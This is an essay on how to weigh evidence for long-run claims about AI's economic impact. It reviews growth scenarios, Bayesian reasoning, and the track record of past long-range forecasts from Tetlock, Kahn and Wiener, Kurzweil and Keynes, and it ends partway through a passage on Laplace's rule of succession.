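# Evidence for Long-Run Claims About AI: Stagnation, Steady Growth or Flourishing

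## The competing claims and why they are hard to test

Economists, AI researchers and historians disagree about what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to the economy and to people's lives over the coming decades. Some expect progress to fade in spite of AI, some expect income to keep rising at about the pace of recent generations, and others expect a break with all of modern history. The usual measure is growth in income per person, which in the United States has averaged about 2% a year since 1870, through the Great Depression, electrification and the internet. At that rate income doubles every 35 years. The dispute is about the course of technology, the economy and human welfare over decades or longer, so nobody can settle it by direct observation today. People argue instead from indirect evidence: the record of past forecasts, historical analogies, trends, growth models, measurements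 of today's economy, expert opinion and detailed scenarios.

### Three trajectories

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, sort the possibilities by whether innovations or bottlenecks grow faster. Innovations are new ideas that people put to use and spread. Bottlenecks are obstacles that hold up other progress. If chemists can design a drug in a day but doctors must still test it on patients for years, the trial is the bottleneck. Fisher and Severini assume that both innovations and bottlenecks multiply as technology advances, and that later bottlenecks take more accumulated technology to break.

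- Stagnation: bottlenecks (B) grow faster than innovations (I), or B > I. Each new idea costs more time and effort than the one before, and the slowdown compounds.
- Steady growth, which they call "steady-state": B = I. Problems get harder, but new ideas keep pace.
- Accelerating growth, their "Singularity": B < I. Each innovation makes the next one cheaper, so the rate of progress itself keeps rising.

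Fisher and Severini sometimes describe the Singularity world as one of exponential growth, which can be confusing because steady growth is also exponential. Income after *t* years is $Y_0(1+g)^t$, and this curve keeps getting steeper even when the growth rate *g* is fixed at 0.02. Growth accelerates when *g* rises and stagnates when *g* falls towards zero. They offer the three worlds as ideal types, and an economy could pass from one to another.

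The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey makes a conditional case for stagnation. In *How Progress Ends* (2025), Frey examines a thousand years of cases, including Song China, Victorian Britain and the Soviet Union, and concludes that stagnation follows when institutions fail to adapt to new technology. On *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable*, a podcast from the European Corporate Governance Institute, Frey suggests that both the United States and China may be heading that way. In an International Monetary Fund podcast, *Carl Benedikt Frey on AI and Growth* (2025), Frey argues that as a few firms come to dominate the industries that use AI, they will push the technology towards automating existing work and away from inventing new products. Frey told the World Economic Forum's podcast at Davos in 2026 that automation alone would have given the world cheap textiles and productive farms since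 1800, but no vaccines, aeroplanes or computers. If institutions do adapt, Frey's argument gives no reason to expect stagnation.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites one of the clearest figures for steady growth, a 2025 projection by Arnon with the Wharton Budget Model. In that projection, AI raises gross domestic product (GDP) by 1.5% by 2035 and by 3.7% by 2075. An economy growing at 2% a year gains 3.7% in under two years, so on this projection AI adds less than two years of ordinary growth over half a century. Other claims cover a shorter period. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which draws on the economist Charles Jones, limits its claim to the period in its title. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls acceleration "distinctly possible" but expects "weak links",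 the tasks that machines still cannot do, to delay it.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says AI could accelerate growth to 10–15% a year. In his essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner puts growth at 30% a year "and beyond" within a decade. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) quote both in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* and answer "probably not". They think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. That rate is hard to classify as stagnation, steady growth or flourishing, because it is more than twice the historical pace but far below explosive growth. They advise thinking about income levels before growth rates. Thirty years of growth at 2% makes people 1.8 times as rich, compared with four times at 4.7% and a hundred times at 16.6%.

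### Two camps

Fisher and Severini classify the people in the debate as well as the possible futures. "Transformationalists" hold that continued AI development will change society profoundly, usually through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks. "Skeptics" doubt this, for widely varying reasons. Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Strength refers to how certain a person claims to be, so a weak transformationalist can still expect an enormous change.

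The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge was a strong transformationalist. In 1983 he declared a technological singularity inevitable, though he granted that nobody could yet predict the process leading to it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil dates the fusion of human and machine intelligence to the mid-2040s and calls it our destiny. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the weak form of the position. He considers a "posthuman" future likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is technically feasible, neither of which is guaranteed. Among skeptics, Theodore Modis takes the weak position. He shares Kurzweil's ambition to forecast technology over very long spans but fits a curve that levels off. The philosopher Margaret Boden is a strong skeptic who doubts that such long-range prediction is worth attempting. Fisher and Severini put the economist Daron Acemoglu close to Boden because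 he deliberately ended an estimate of AI's effects at ten years.

The camps do not each correspond to one trajectory. Skeptics include people who expect stagnation, people who expect 2% growth indefinitely, and people who decline to make a forecast. The last group's views are hard to test because there is no forecast to compare with outcomes.

What divides the camps has also changed since early 2025. Moll and Imas describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in capabilities is already under way; their doubts are about its effect on GDP. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls such people "economic skeptics", who may differ on when the technology will arrive but expect economic transformation in the 2040s or later. It contrasts them with "scaling maximalists", who expect larger versions of present designs, together with AI-assisted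 research, to yield AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Karger and colleagues likewise found that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it will come.

### Growth and flourishing

The three trajectories describe only the pace of progress, which does not settle whether anyone's life gets better. Fisher and Severini deliberately set that question aside. Flourishing means people's lives going well, and income, health and life satisfaction each measure it only in part.

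Growth can come without flourishing. GDP per person is an average, so it doubles whether everybody's income doubles or the richest tenth takes the whole gain. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* includes a scenario in which AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030 and the economy grows at twice its normal rate, but knowledge workers' wages do not rise, although other workers gain. In a 2024 model by the economist Anton Korinek, which Karger and colleagues summarise, productivity grows by more than 18% a year and wages collapse unless governments redistribute.

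AI could also improve well-being in ways that growth figures miss. Conversable Economist raises the possibility that AI-based research could give the average person now alive several more decades of healthy life, and suggests that such gains may matter more for well-being than AI's effect on total growth. Moll and Imas add that GDP may miss some of the welfare gains from AI.

"Stagnation or flourishing?" is thus two questions, and a person can answer them in any combination. Someone who expects 2% growth and a cure for Alzheimer's disease disagrees with Amodei about the economy but may agree with him almost entirely about how good life will be in 2050. Similarly, a strong productivity figure is evidence about growth, but using it as evidence of flourishing requires a further argument about who gets the income and what they do with it.

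### How far evidence should move a belief

Take two rival views: A, that growth will accelerate, and B, that it will stay near 2%. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence E should shift someone's confidence between them. In odds form:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

The left side is the odds after seeing the evidence. The first term on the right, the prior odds, is the odds before seeing it. The last term, the likelihood ratio, is how much more probable the evidence is if A is true than if B is.

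Suppose someone starts at even odds between A and B, then sees several years of healthy productivity figures. Believers in A had given such figures a probability of 0.8, and believers in B had given them 0.7. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.7, so the odds move from 1:1 to 8:7, and confidence in A rises from 50% to 8/15, or about 53%. Believers in A can fairly say they predicted the figures, but believers in B can say so almost as fairly. If believers in B had given those figures a probability of only 0.1, the same data would have moved the odds to 8:1 and confidence in A to about 89%.

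One common source of prior odds is a base rate, which is how often something has happened among similar past cases. The base rate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that someone treats as comparable. Steady growth looks normal if the reference class is the United States since 1870, but Frey points out that stagnation looks normal if it is all of human history. Anyone who gives most weight to the Industrial Revolution has a precedent for growth speeding up.

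Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) attributes the long deadlock between the two groups to this arithmetic. The arguments on each side are weak, so they should not move anybody far, and people end up close to where they began. If one person puts 5% on acceleration and another puts 25% on it, the 8:7 evidence moves them to 5.7% and 27.6%. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has not closed. The first person would need about 22 such pieces of evidence to reach even odds, and the pieces would have to be independent. Twenty-two quarters of GDP figures would not be independent, because a single boom affects many of them.

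### Why the likelihood ratios stay close to one

One reason these claims are hard to test is that long-run forecasts, those that reach ten or more years ahead, come due after most of the decisions that depend on them, and some come due after everyone now arguing is dead. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, describes a model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI raises output by 4% by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Someone who believes that model and someone who expects permanent 2% growth would predict almost the same thing for the rest of their lives. The boldest claims are easier to check because they come due sooner. Aschenbrenner's forecast, for example, will have failed if growth is nowhere near 30% by the mid-2030s. Even then, the failure would be stronger evidence against the date than against the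 trajectory, since a believer could expect the same trajectory to start later.

Long-run claims about AI are also hard to test because there is no control group. A drug trial compares patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not, but nobody can rerun the twenty-first century without AI. The same problem makes past growth hard to interpret. Jones observes that electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived without changing the 2% growth trend. This could mean that great inventions do not speed up growth, but Conversable Economist notes that the economy may have needed all of them just to stay at 2%. If so, those inventions had a large effect even though the trend stayed flat, and growth would slow if their successor were weaker.

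The same difficulty affects current data. Syverson (2026) reports that US output per hour worked grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. AI may be contributing, but the rise began when AI investment was still small and Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at an unusual rate as the pandemic eased.

The claims are also hard to test because bottlenecks and innovations have no unit, so nobody can check directly whether B exceeds I. Economists instead measure technological progress by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. They calculate its growth by subtraction. If output grows 3% while capital grows 3% and labour 1%, and capital has a weight of one third, the inputs account for about 1.7 points and TFP for the other 1.3. That remainder includes everything the accounts miss, including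 measurement error. Economists can also use the same measure and still disagree. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers, one by Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that put different assumptions into the same TFP formula. Acemoglu's estimate was about 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year, and Aghion and Bunel's was 0.5 to 1.3.

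"Rapid AI progress" is even vaguer. The Forecasting Research Institute has no measure of it, so in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) it asked experts to guess what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose a "rapid" scenario as the closest match to reality. The average answer was 23%. This is a forecast of the panel's opinions, not a 23% chance of rapid progress. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report first presented the figure as a plain probability, and the institute reworded the passage after a critic objected.

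Even where the terms are clear, people with opposite long-run views often expect the same things over the next few years. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy*, reports a survey of economists, AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments). In each group, about 80% expected little to change between 2026 and the end of 2030.

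Two rival works from April 2025 provide a sharper case. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and capabilities then advance rapidly, while *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay that treats AI as a tool whose effects arrive slowly. The two teams later wrote a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The *AI 2027* team still expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade. But all five co-authors agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until some strong form of AGI appears. They also agree that models will probably max out existing benchmarks by 2028, though this won't mean they can automate real jobs.

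Weak growth figures would not show which view is right either, because people who expect a lot from AI and people who expect very little can both forecast a slow decade. Syverson explains that firms adopting a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most of the economy as electricity did, must first spend heavily on training and reorganisation. National accounts mostly record that spending as a cost and leave out the know-how it builds, so measured productivity can be too low for well over a decade before it catches up.

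Finally, forecasts can affect the outcomes they predict. Vinge argued in 1993 that people would do whatever it took to be first to build superintelligent machines. Fisher and Severini warn that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. Such a race would seem to prove the forecasters right, even though their forecasts had helped to start it. Conversely, a warning that leads people to prevent the predicted outcome looks mistaken afterwards.

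Governments are also already budgeting on AI forecasts that nobody can yet test. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the US Congressional Budget Office first built an AI productivity gain into its baseline in February 2026. If the recent rise in productivity proves temporary, the error could add roughly $2.2 trillion to federal borrowing over ten years.

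### Untestable now, but not beyond evidence

Fisher and Severini write that the answers to the questions dividing the camps are "not liable to scientific proof". They are right that no observation available today would oblige either side to give up its claim. But some evidence almost certainly bears on the claims, because it would be irrelevant only if every observation were exactly as probable under one claim as under the other. Syverson, for instance, finds that sectors that adopted AI more heavily also saw a larger pickup in their contribution to productivity growth, though chance could explain the pattern. That result is a little more probable if AI is already raising productivity than if it is not, so it justifies a small shift in confidence, and small shifts from independent results compound.

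It also helps to break a claim into conditional forecasts, which predict one thing on the assumption that another happens. Karger and colleagues asked people how much growth they expected overall, and then how much they expected under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 4% growth in that case and 2% otherwise. Their overall forecast is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4%, which looks like a forecast of ordinary growth and hides their belief that rapid AI progress would double the growth rate. Someone who expects 2.4% whatever AI does would give the same overall forecast, and only the conditional forecasts would show the difference. However, a conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition never occurs.

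For questions that do resolve, forecasters commonly use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. But the score needs a lot of questions. If events really happen 80% of the time, a forecaster who always says 0.8 will average 0.16 and one who always says 0.7 will average 0.17, and it takes roughly 250 independent questions to rule out luck as a plausible explanation for the gap. A forecast about 2075 is only one question, and it can't be scored until then. In the meantime, the forecaster can be scored only on shorter-range questions, and it is uncertain whether skill at those carries over to the long run.

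## How well past long-range forecasts have done

Some thinkers argue that forecasting accurately decades ahead is impossible in principle. The evidence against this view is a small, uneven set of old forecasts whose target dates have passed.

### Is long-range forecasting possible at all?

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument that the course of history cannot be predicted. He argued that the growth of human knowledge strongly affects history, and that no rational or scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which Popper defended on logical grounds. A forecaster who could say today exactly what scientists will discover in 2050 would already have made the discovery.

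Popper accepted social forecasts of what will happen under stated conditions, and he limited his argument against prediction to developments that depend on new knowledge. Claims about AI in 2060 do depend on new knowledge. But his argument covers the content of future discoveries, and a claim about growth is mostly about their pace. Nobody in 1900 could have described a transistor, yet anyone who forecast 2% annual growth in US income per person for the coming century would have been about right. Whether the pace of discovery is steady enough to forecast is an empirical question.

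A second argument is based on chaos and path dependence. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting point grow exponentially. Suppose an error doubles every three days. Measuring the starting point ten times as accurately then extends the useful forecast by only about ten days, and a hundred times as accurately by about twenty. Path dependence means that early accidents can determine the later course of events, so a forecaster who doesn't foresee the accident will also miss everything that follows from it. If societies behave like this, better data and cleverer experts will hardly improve long-range forecasts.

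The case for long-range forecasting is that some things are much less sensitive to small disturbances than others. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), compare forecasters with structural engineers. An engineer can't name the day a house will slide down a hill, but can estimate how fast the risk rises based on the steepness of the hill, the type of soil and the depth of the foundations. National borders and the list of nuclear powers also change slowly and for partly known reasons, and some systems tend to return to balance after a shock. If this is right, people should be able to forecast at least a few topics decades ahead better than chance.

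### A test over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts that could test this, as a sideline to a larger study of expert judgement. In 1988 and 1997 he asked people for probabilities over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last of these forecasts came due in 2022. He asked how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power and back the declaration with at least one verifiable test explosion. In 1997 only, he also asked 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

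Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear proliferation. The 34 participants in 1997 included 11 proliferation specialists and nine specialists in borders and secession. The others were well-educated generalists. Tetlock and colleagues compared everyone's Brier scores (lower is better) with those of two mechanical rules. The first is to always forecast no change, and the second is to always forecast change at the frequency with which it turned out to happen, which gives the second rule the benefit of hindsight.

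| Topic and horizon | Share that happened | "No change" rule | Hindsight frequency rule | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
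| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear proliferation, the specialists' error at 25 years was half that of a rule based on the true frequency. They gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. When specialists put a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists, so they were not simply predicting danger everywhere. In notes from 1997, one forecaster picked out South Asia and North Korea as the places to worry about and estimated that North Korea was five to ten years from a bomb. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

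On borders, the specialists were no more accurate than the other forecasters, and everyone's error grew about two and a half times as fast as the horizon lengthened as it did on proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues think this is most likely because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while nobody has equally firm principles for predicting when a state will break up. Both groups still did better than the hindsight rule, though only slightly at 25 years. Averaging everyone's forecasts improved accuracy on both topics, especially at the longest horizon.

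Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The samples were small, they measured expertise crudely (in 1988, by one true-or-false question about the person's career), and forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. The probability scale went up in steps of 0.1, so forecasters could not choose anything between zero and 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. They also chose questions on which forecasters had a fair chance, in what they call "a placid period of history".

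The result also calls for caution because only three countries changed nuclear status. The significance test behind the specialists' edge treats 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate observations, but only ten were positive, and five of those were for Pakistan. The result is good evidence that people can sometimes forecast 25 years ahead, but much weaker evidence about how often they can.

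Luck could also have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, against 13% from everyone else. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. Had it happened by 2007, their average Brier score on the 10- and 25-year versions of the question would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. With only one outcome to go on, the scores can't show whether the specialists judged the risk well or were lucky. The two groups also gave almost the same chance of nuclear use within a century, 40% and 42%, so their track records don't help in choosing between those forecasts. Later exercises, such as a 2022 tournament on existential risk, have also collected forecasts for 2100, but only the questions with near dates can be scored so far.

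### How risk adds up over time

Forecasts over different horizons have to fit together, and people often get this wrong. Suppose an event has probability *f* in each year. The chance that it does not happen in one year is 1 − *f*, and the chance that it does not happen in any of *T* years is that number multiplied by itself *T* times. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-f)^T$$

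Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which comes to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%, over a century. Adding up the yearly chances gives 100%, which is too high, and averaging them gives 1%, which is far too low. Small disagreements about the yearly chance also lead to large ones over a century, since 0.5% a year gives 39% and 2% a year gives 87%.

Forecasters in the 25-year study came closer to this formula than to simple addition, but most of those who started at 10% or more for the first five years then raised their figures too little. The coarse scale added to the error for rare events. A forecaster who thought the five-year chance was 3% would have rounded it down to zero, which stays at zero when compounded over 25 years, whereas 3% every five years compounds to 14%.

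The formula assumes that *f* is constant and that the years are independent. If *f* varies but the years are still independent, *P* becomes $1-\prod_{t}(1-f_t)$. Uncertainty about *f* also changes the result. Someone who thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be zero or 2% has an average of 1%, but their chance over a century is half of 87%, or about 43%, rather than the 63.4% that a known 1% would give. Most people who are unsure about AI are probably closer to this position. If they give a 1% chance that growth takes off next year because they doubt that it can take off at all, compounding that 1% as if each year were a fresh draw would overstate the chance over a longer period.

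### Why older forecasts are hard to score

Tetlock designed his questions so that somebody could score them later. Most people who wrote about the distant future did not, and Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it hard to learn much from them. He was working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He gives seven reasons:

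1. Many forecasts are too vague. A 1964 report expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet met that description in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions.
2. Some precise forecasts are uncheckable in practice. A 1980 report expected 400 cities of over a million people in 2000, but neither source that the checkers found had a figure for that exact year.
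3. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities. Being right half the time is fine for someone who claimed 50% confidence and terrible for someone who claimed 90%.
4. There is usually no baseline, such as a poll from the time or a simple extended trend, to show how hard the forecasts were.
5. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since in many cases nobody planned to check.
6. Hardly any study can isolate what made some forecasts better than others, because nobody assigned methods at random.
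7. Old exercises may not resemble the forecasts that people want now.

The fourth problem probably distorts the scores that follow more than the others do, because a forecaster can reach any hit rate by choosing easier things to predict.

### Kahn and Wiener, and the futurists

The most famous case is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, which listed 100 technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Richard Albright had a panel of eight experts assess the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), and they judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. The best-rated items included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

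Muehlhauser (2017) worked out how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They put their own agreement with the list at roughly 90–95%, which is ambiguous. But they also printed a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets give or take a factor of five, meaning a probability between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have given the innovations on the main list a probability above 83%. On that reading they were hugely overconfident. Their hit rate might still be respectable for such bold predictions, but that is hard to judge without a baseline. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, later scored the same list and found that 49% had clearly happened and another 25% had come close, so the overall score does not depend much on Albright's panel.

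About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than 50%. Albright asks whether Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had made computing unusually predictable. That would fit the idea that people are best at forecasting things that change at a regular pace. But this evidence comes from one field in one book, and a forecaster in 1967 who relied on steady progress in spaceflight would have done badly.

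For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky asked the firm Arb Research to find and score predictions in the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for accurate predictions. The table gives the share of predictions looking at least 30 years ahead that were correct, excluding ambiguous ones, with the number scored in brackets.

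| Writer | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (52) | 73% (15) | 48% (21) |
| Clarke | 47% (277) | 51% (167) | 58% (24) |
| Heinlein | 32% (60) | 41% (34) | 6% (17) |

In 1964 Asimov expected that by 2014 people would read documents on their phone screens and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky calls Asimov's record quite impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad, and concludes that thoughtful people making casual guesses are not hopeless. Karnofsky had a stake in this conclusion, since he had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. The evidence is also thinner than the totals suggest, because most of the predictions had no date and Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's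 dated predictions. Only 18 predictions from all three men were difficult, technical and clearly dated, and 11 of those came true.

Dan Luu's *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022) found much lower accuracy. Luu took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored Ray Kurzweil at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon at 10%. Peter Diamandis, an admirer of Kurzweil, had scored the same list of Kurzweil's predictions at 86%, which suggests that a percentage alone is worth very little. Luu also scored the economist Bryan Caplan at 100%, and explains that Caplan mostly took the safe side of other people's bad bets.

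Luu's account of why forecasters failed may be more useful than the scores. The worst applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially, and they did not study their own mistakes. The better ones knew their subject in depth. Luu picked this better group from memory, which could bias the comparison, but Tetlock's proliferation specialists also fit the pattern.

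### Simple models and the economy

Economic growth allows a cleaner test, because the data go back to the 1870s and a computer can make a forecast as if it were still 1918. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) does this for ten variables in up to 18 countries. It fits six simple models to 48 years of data, forecasts the average of each variable over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moves forward a year and repeats the exercise, up to 2020. Each forecast is a range that should contain the outcome 68% of the time, and a model is well calibrated if its ranges do so.

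An autoregressive model, in which each year's value depends partly on the previous year's, did well for variables that tend to return to an average, such as growth in GDP per person. Its forecast ranges contained the outcome 70% of the time at 10 years and 66% at 25 years (medians across countries and variables). At 50 years the figure was 54%, and coverage varied so much between series that Lunsford and West found no model well calibrated at that horizon. A simpler model that treats every year as an independent draw gave ranges that were much too narrow overall, containing the outcome 50%, 42% and 27% of the time at the three horizons.

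For variables that wander, such as interest rates, the best choice was a random walk, which uses the latest value as its forecast and widens the range around it further into the future. It was reasonably well calibrated out to 25 years, but only with ranges typically more than six times as wide as the simplest model's, so a well-calibrated forecast can still be very uncertain.

The long-horizon results also rest on fewer independent tests than they seem to, because each series had at most four 25-year periods that did not overlap and only two 50-year ones. The data come almost entirely from rich countries since 1870, a period with two world wars and a depression but no lasting acceleration like the Industrial Revolution. These results support putting a wide range around a forecast of steady growth for the next 25 years, but they can't show how accurate the same models would have been if growth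 had changed trajectory.

### Keynes's grandchildren

At the start of the Great Depression, John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that people in the leading countries would be four to eight times as rich a century later. He also thought they would work only about 15 hours a week, and more out of habit than need.

Keynes's income forecast has done very well. A fourfold rise in a century requires growth of 1.4% a year, and an eightfold rise requires 2.1%. At the long-run US rate of 2% a year, Americans would be about 6.7 times as rich in 2026 as in 1930, with four years of the forecast period left. Keynes could not have known about computers, jet airliners or most of the other things that produced this growth, but he didn't need to, because he was forecasting a rate. Popper's argument does not rule out this kind of prediction.

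Keynes's forecast of a 15-hour working week failed. A full-time job still takes around 40 hours a week in the United States and Britain. Keynes was again extending a real trend, since the average full-time week in America had fallen from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930. But another 22-hour drop over the next century would have brought it only to 25, so his forecast went well beyond the trend, which later stopped. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* (2012) dates the end of the fall in hours to the 1980s and attributes it to distribution, since the well-off took most of the gains in productivity after that. Another explanation is that people preferred buying more things, including things that did not exist in 1930, to taking more time off.

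Either way, the forecast of hours, like claims about flourishing, depended on who would receive the money and what they would want to do with it. One essay can't establish a general rule, and people remember this one partly because half of it came true. But it shows that a forecast can be right about growth over almost a century and still be wrong about how people would live.

### Which kinds of claim came true

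The largest collection of forecasts across subjects comes from Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study that Muehlhauser commissioned. Mullins checked 435 forecasts from reports published between 1964 and 2000. He usually counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. Forecasts about population succeeded 41% of the time, about natural resources 40%, about technology 37% and about the economy 18%.

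The economic figure seems inconsistent with Lunsford and West's results. This is probably partly because the older forecasters named a single number or event, while Lunsford and West's models gave a range with only 68% confidence. The effects of method and subject are also hard to separate, because more than half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises. Across all subjects, those exercises succeeded 30% of the time, against 48% for extrapolation from numerical trends. Expert opinion did worst of the common methods, at 16%, but all of the expert forecasts came from a single report.

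Mullins also found no decline in accuracy at longer horizons, with success rates of 34% for ten-year forecasts and 36% for those over twenty years. But the margin of error Mullins allowed grew with the horizon, so a thirty-year forecast could be nine years out and still count as a success. This would hide much of any real decline, so the result may not contradict Tetlock and colleagues, who found that error grew with the horizon.

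The most accurate forecasts were mostly about large aggregates that changed steadily, such as income per person. Some forecasts of change also did well when the cause was already visible, such as an active weapons programme or the yearly improvement of computer chips. Forecasts that an invention would arrive by a given date usually failed outside computing, and forecasts of borders did worse than forecasts of nuclear status. A forecast of 2% growth over the next 25 years is therefore of a kind that has a good record, but the same forecast over 50 years is not.

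Forecasts of accelerating growth have a shorter and worse record. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu points out that it was actually rising by about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that the worldwide figure was higher mainly because poorer countries were catching up. Kurzweil later moved the date to 2029. According to Karnofsky, Kurzweil's broader 1999 predictions about 2009 were right about as often as wrong, but those about 2019 were wrong almost three times as often as they were right. Karnofsky still thinks that if AI transforms the world this century, Kurzweil will look broadly right but early.

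## Reasoning from historical analogies

Growth records from 1870 onwards show no lasting acceleration, so estimates of how often a technology changes the growth trajectory have to rely on analogies with earlier periods or other kinds of cases. Different people compare AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution or supersonic airliners.

### How the choice of cases drives the answer

A careful argument from analogy has four steps:

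1. Choose a reference class of past cases that resemble AI in some way that matters.
2. Record what happened in every case, including the dull ones, and how long it took.
3. Check whether the causes that mattered then are present now.
4. Adjust the estimate for the differences.

Most of the disagreement comes from step 1. Suppose the question is whether AI will raise growth in income per person in the richest countries from about 2% a year to 4% or more, and keep it there for more than a few generations. At least three reference classes look reasonable.

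One historical analogy for AI is the general-purpose technologies since 1800. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an essay for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) names steam power, electricity, and information and communications technology. After all three, growth in the leading countries was still near 2% a year.

Another analogy is with the two great transitions, to farming and to industry. *Great Divergence and Great Convergence in a Global Perspective* (Goldstone, 2015) ranks the Industrial Revolution above every event since people began to farm and make metal tools. *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025) finds no upward trend in European income per person between 1300 and 1800 outside the north-west of the continent. Growth later reached 2% a year. Figures for the farming transition are much rougher. World population may have grown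 from about 5 million when farming began to 200 million by the year 1, which is less than 0.04% a year but still many times faster than before.

People could also compare AI with inventions that were expected to be revolutionary but mostly changed little, such as the airship, the supersonic airliner and the nuclear explosives that Kahn and Wiener expected miners to use. Nobody has a complete list of these inventions, so suppose there are fifty and none of them doubled growth.

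A simple way to turn such counts into probabilities is Laplace's rule of succession. If something happened in *s* of *n* past cases, the rule gives the next case a probability of

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a short record never produces 0% or 100%. General-purpose technologies, with no doublings in three cases, give 1/5, or 20%. The great transitions, with two in two, give 3/4, or 75%. The overhyped inventions give 1/52, or about 2%. Someone who is unsure where AI belongs can weight the three classes and add up:

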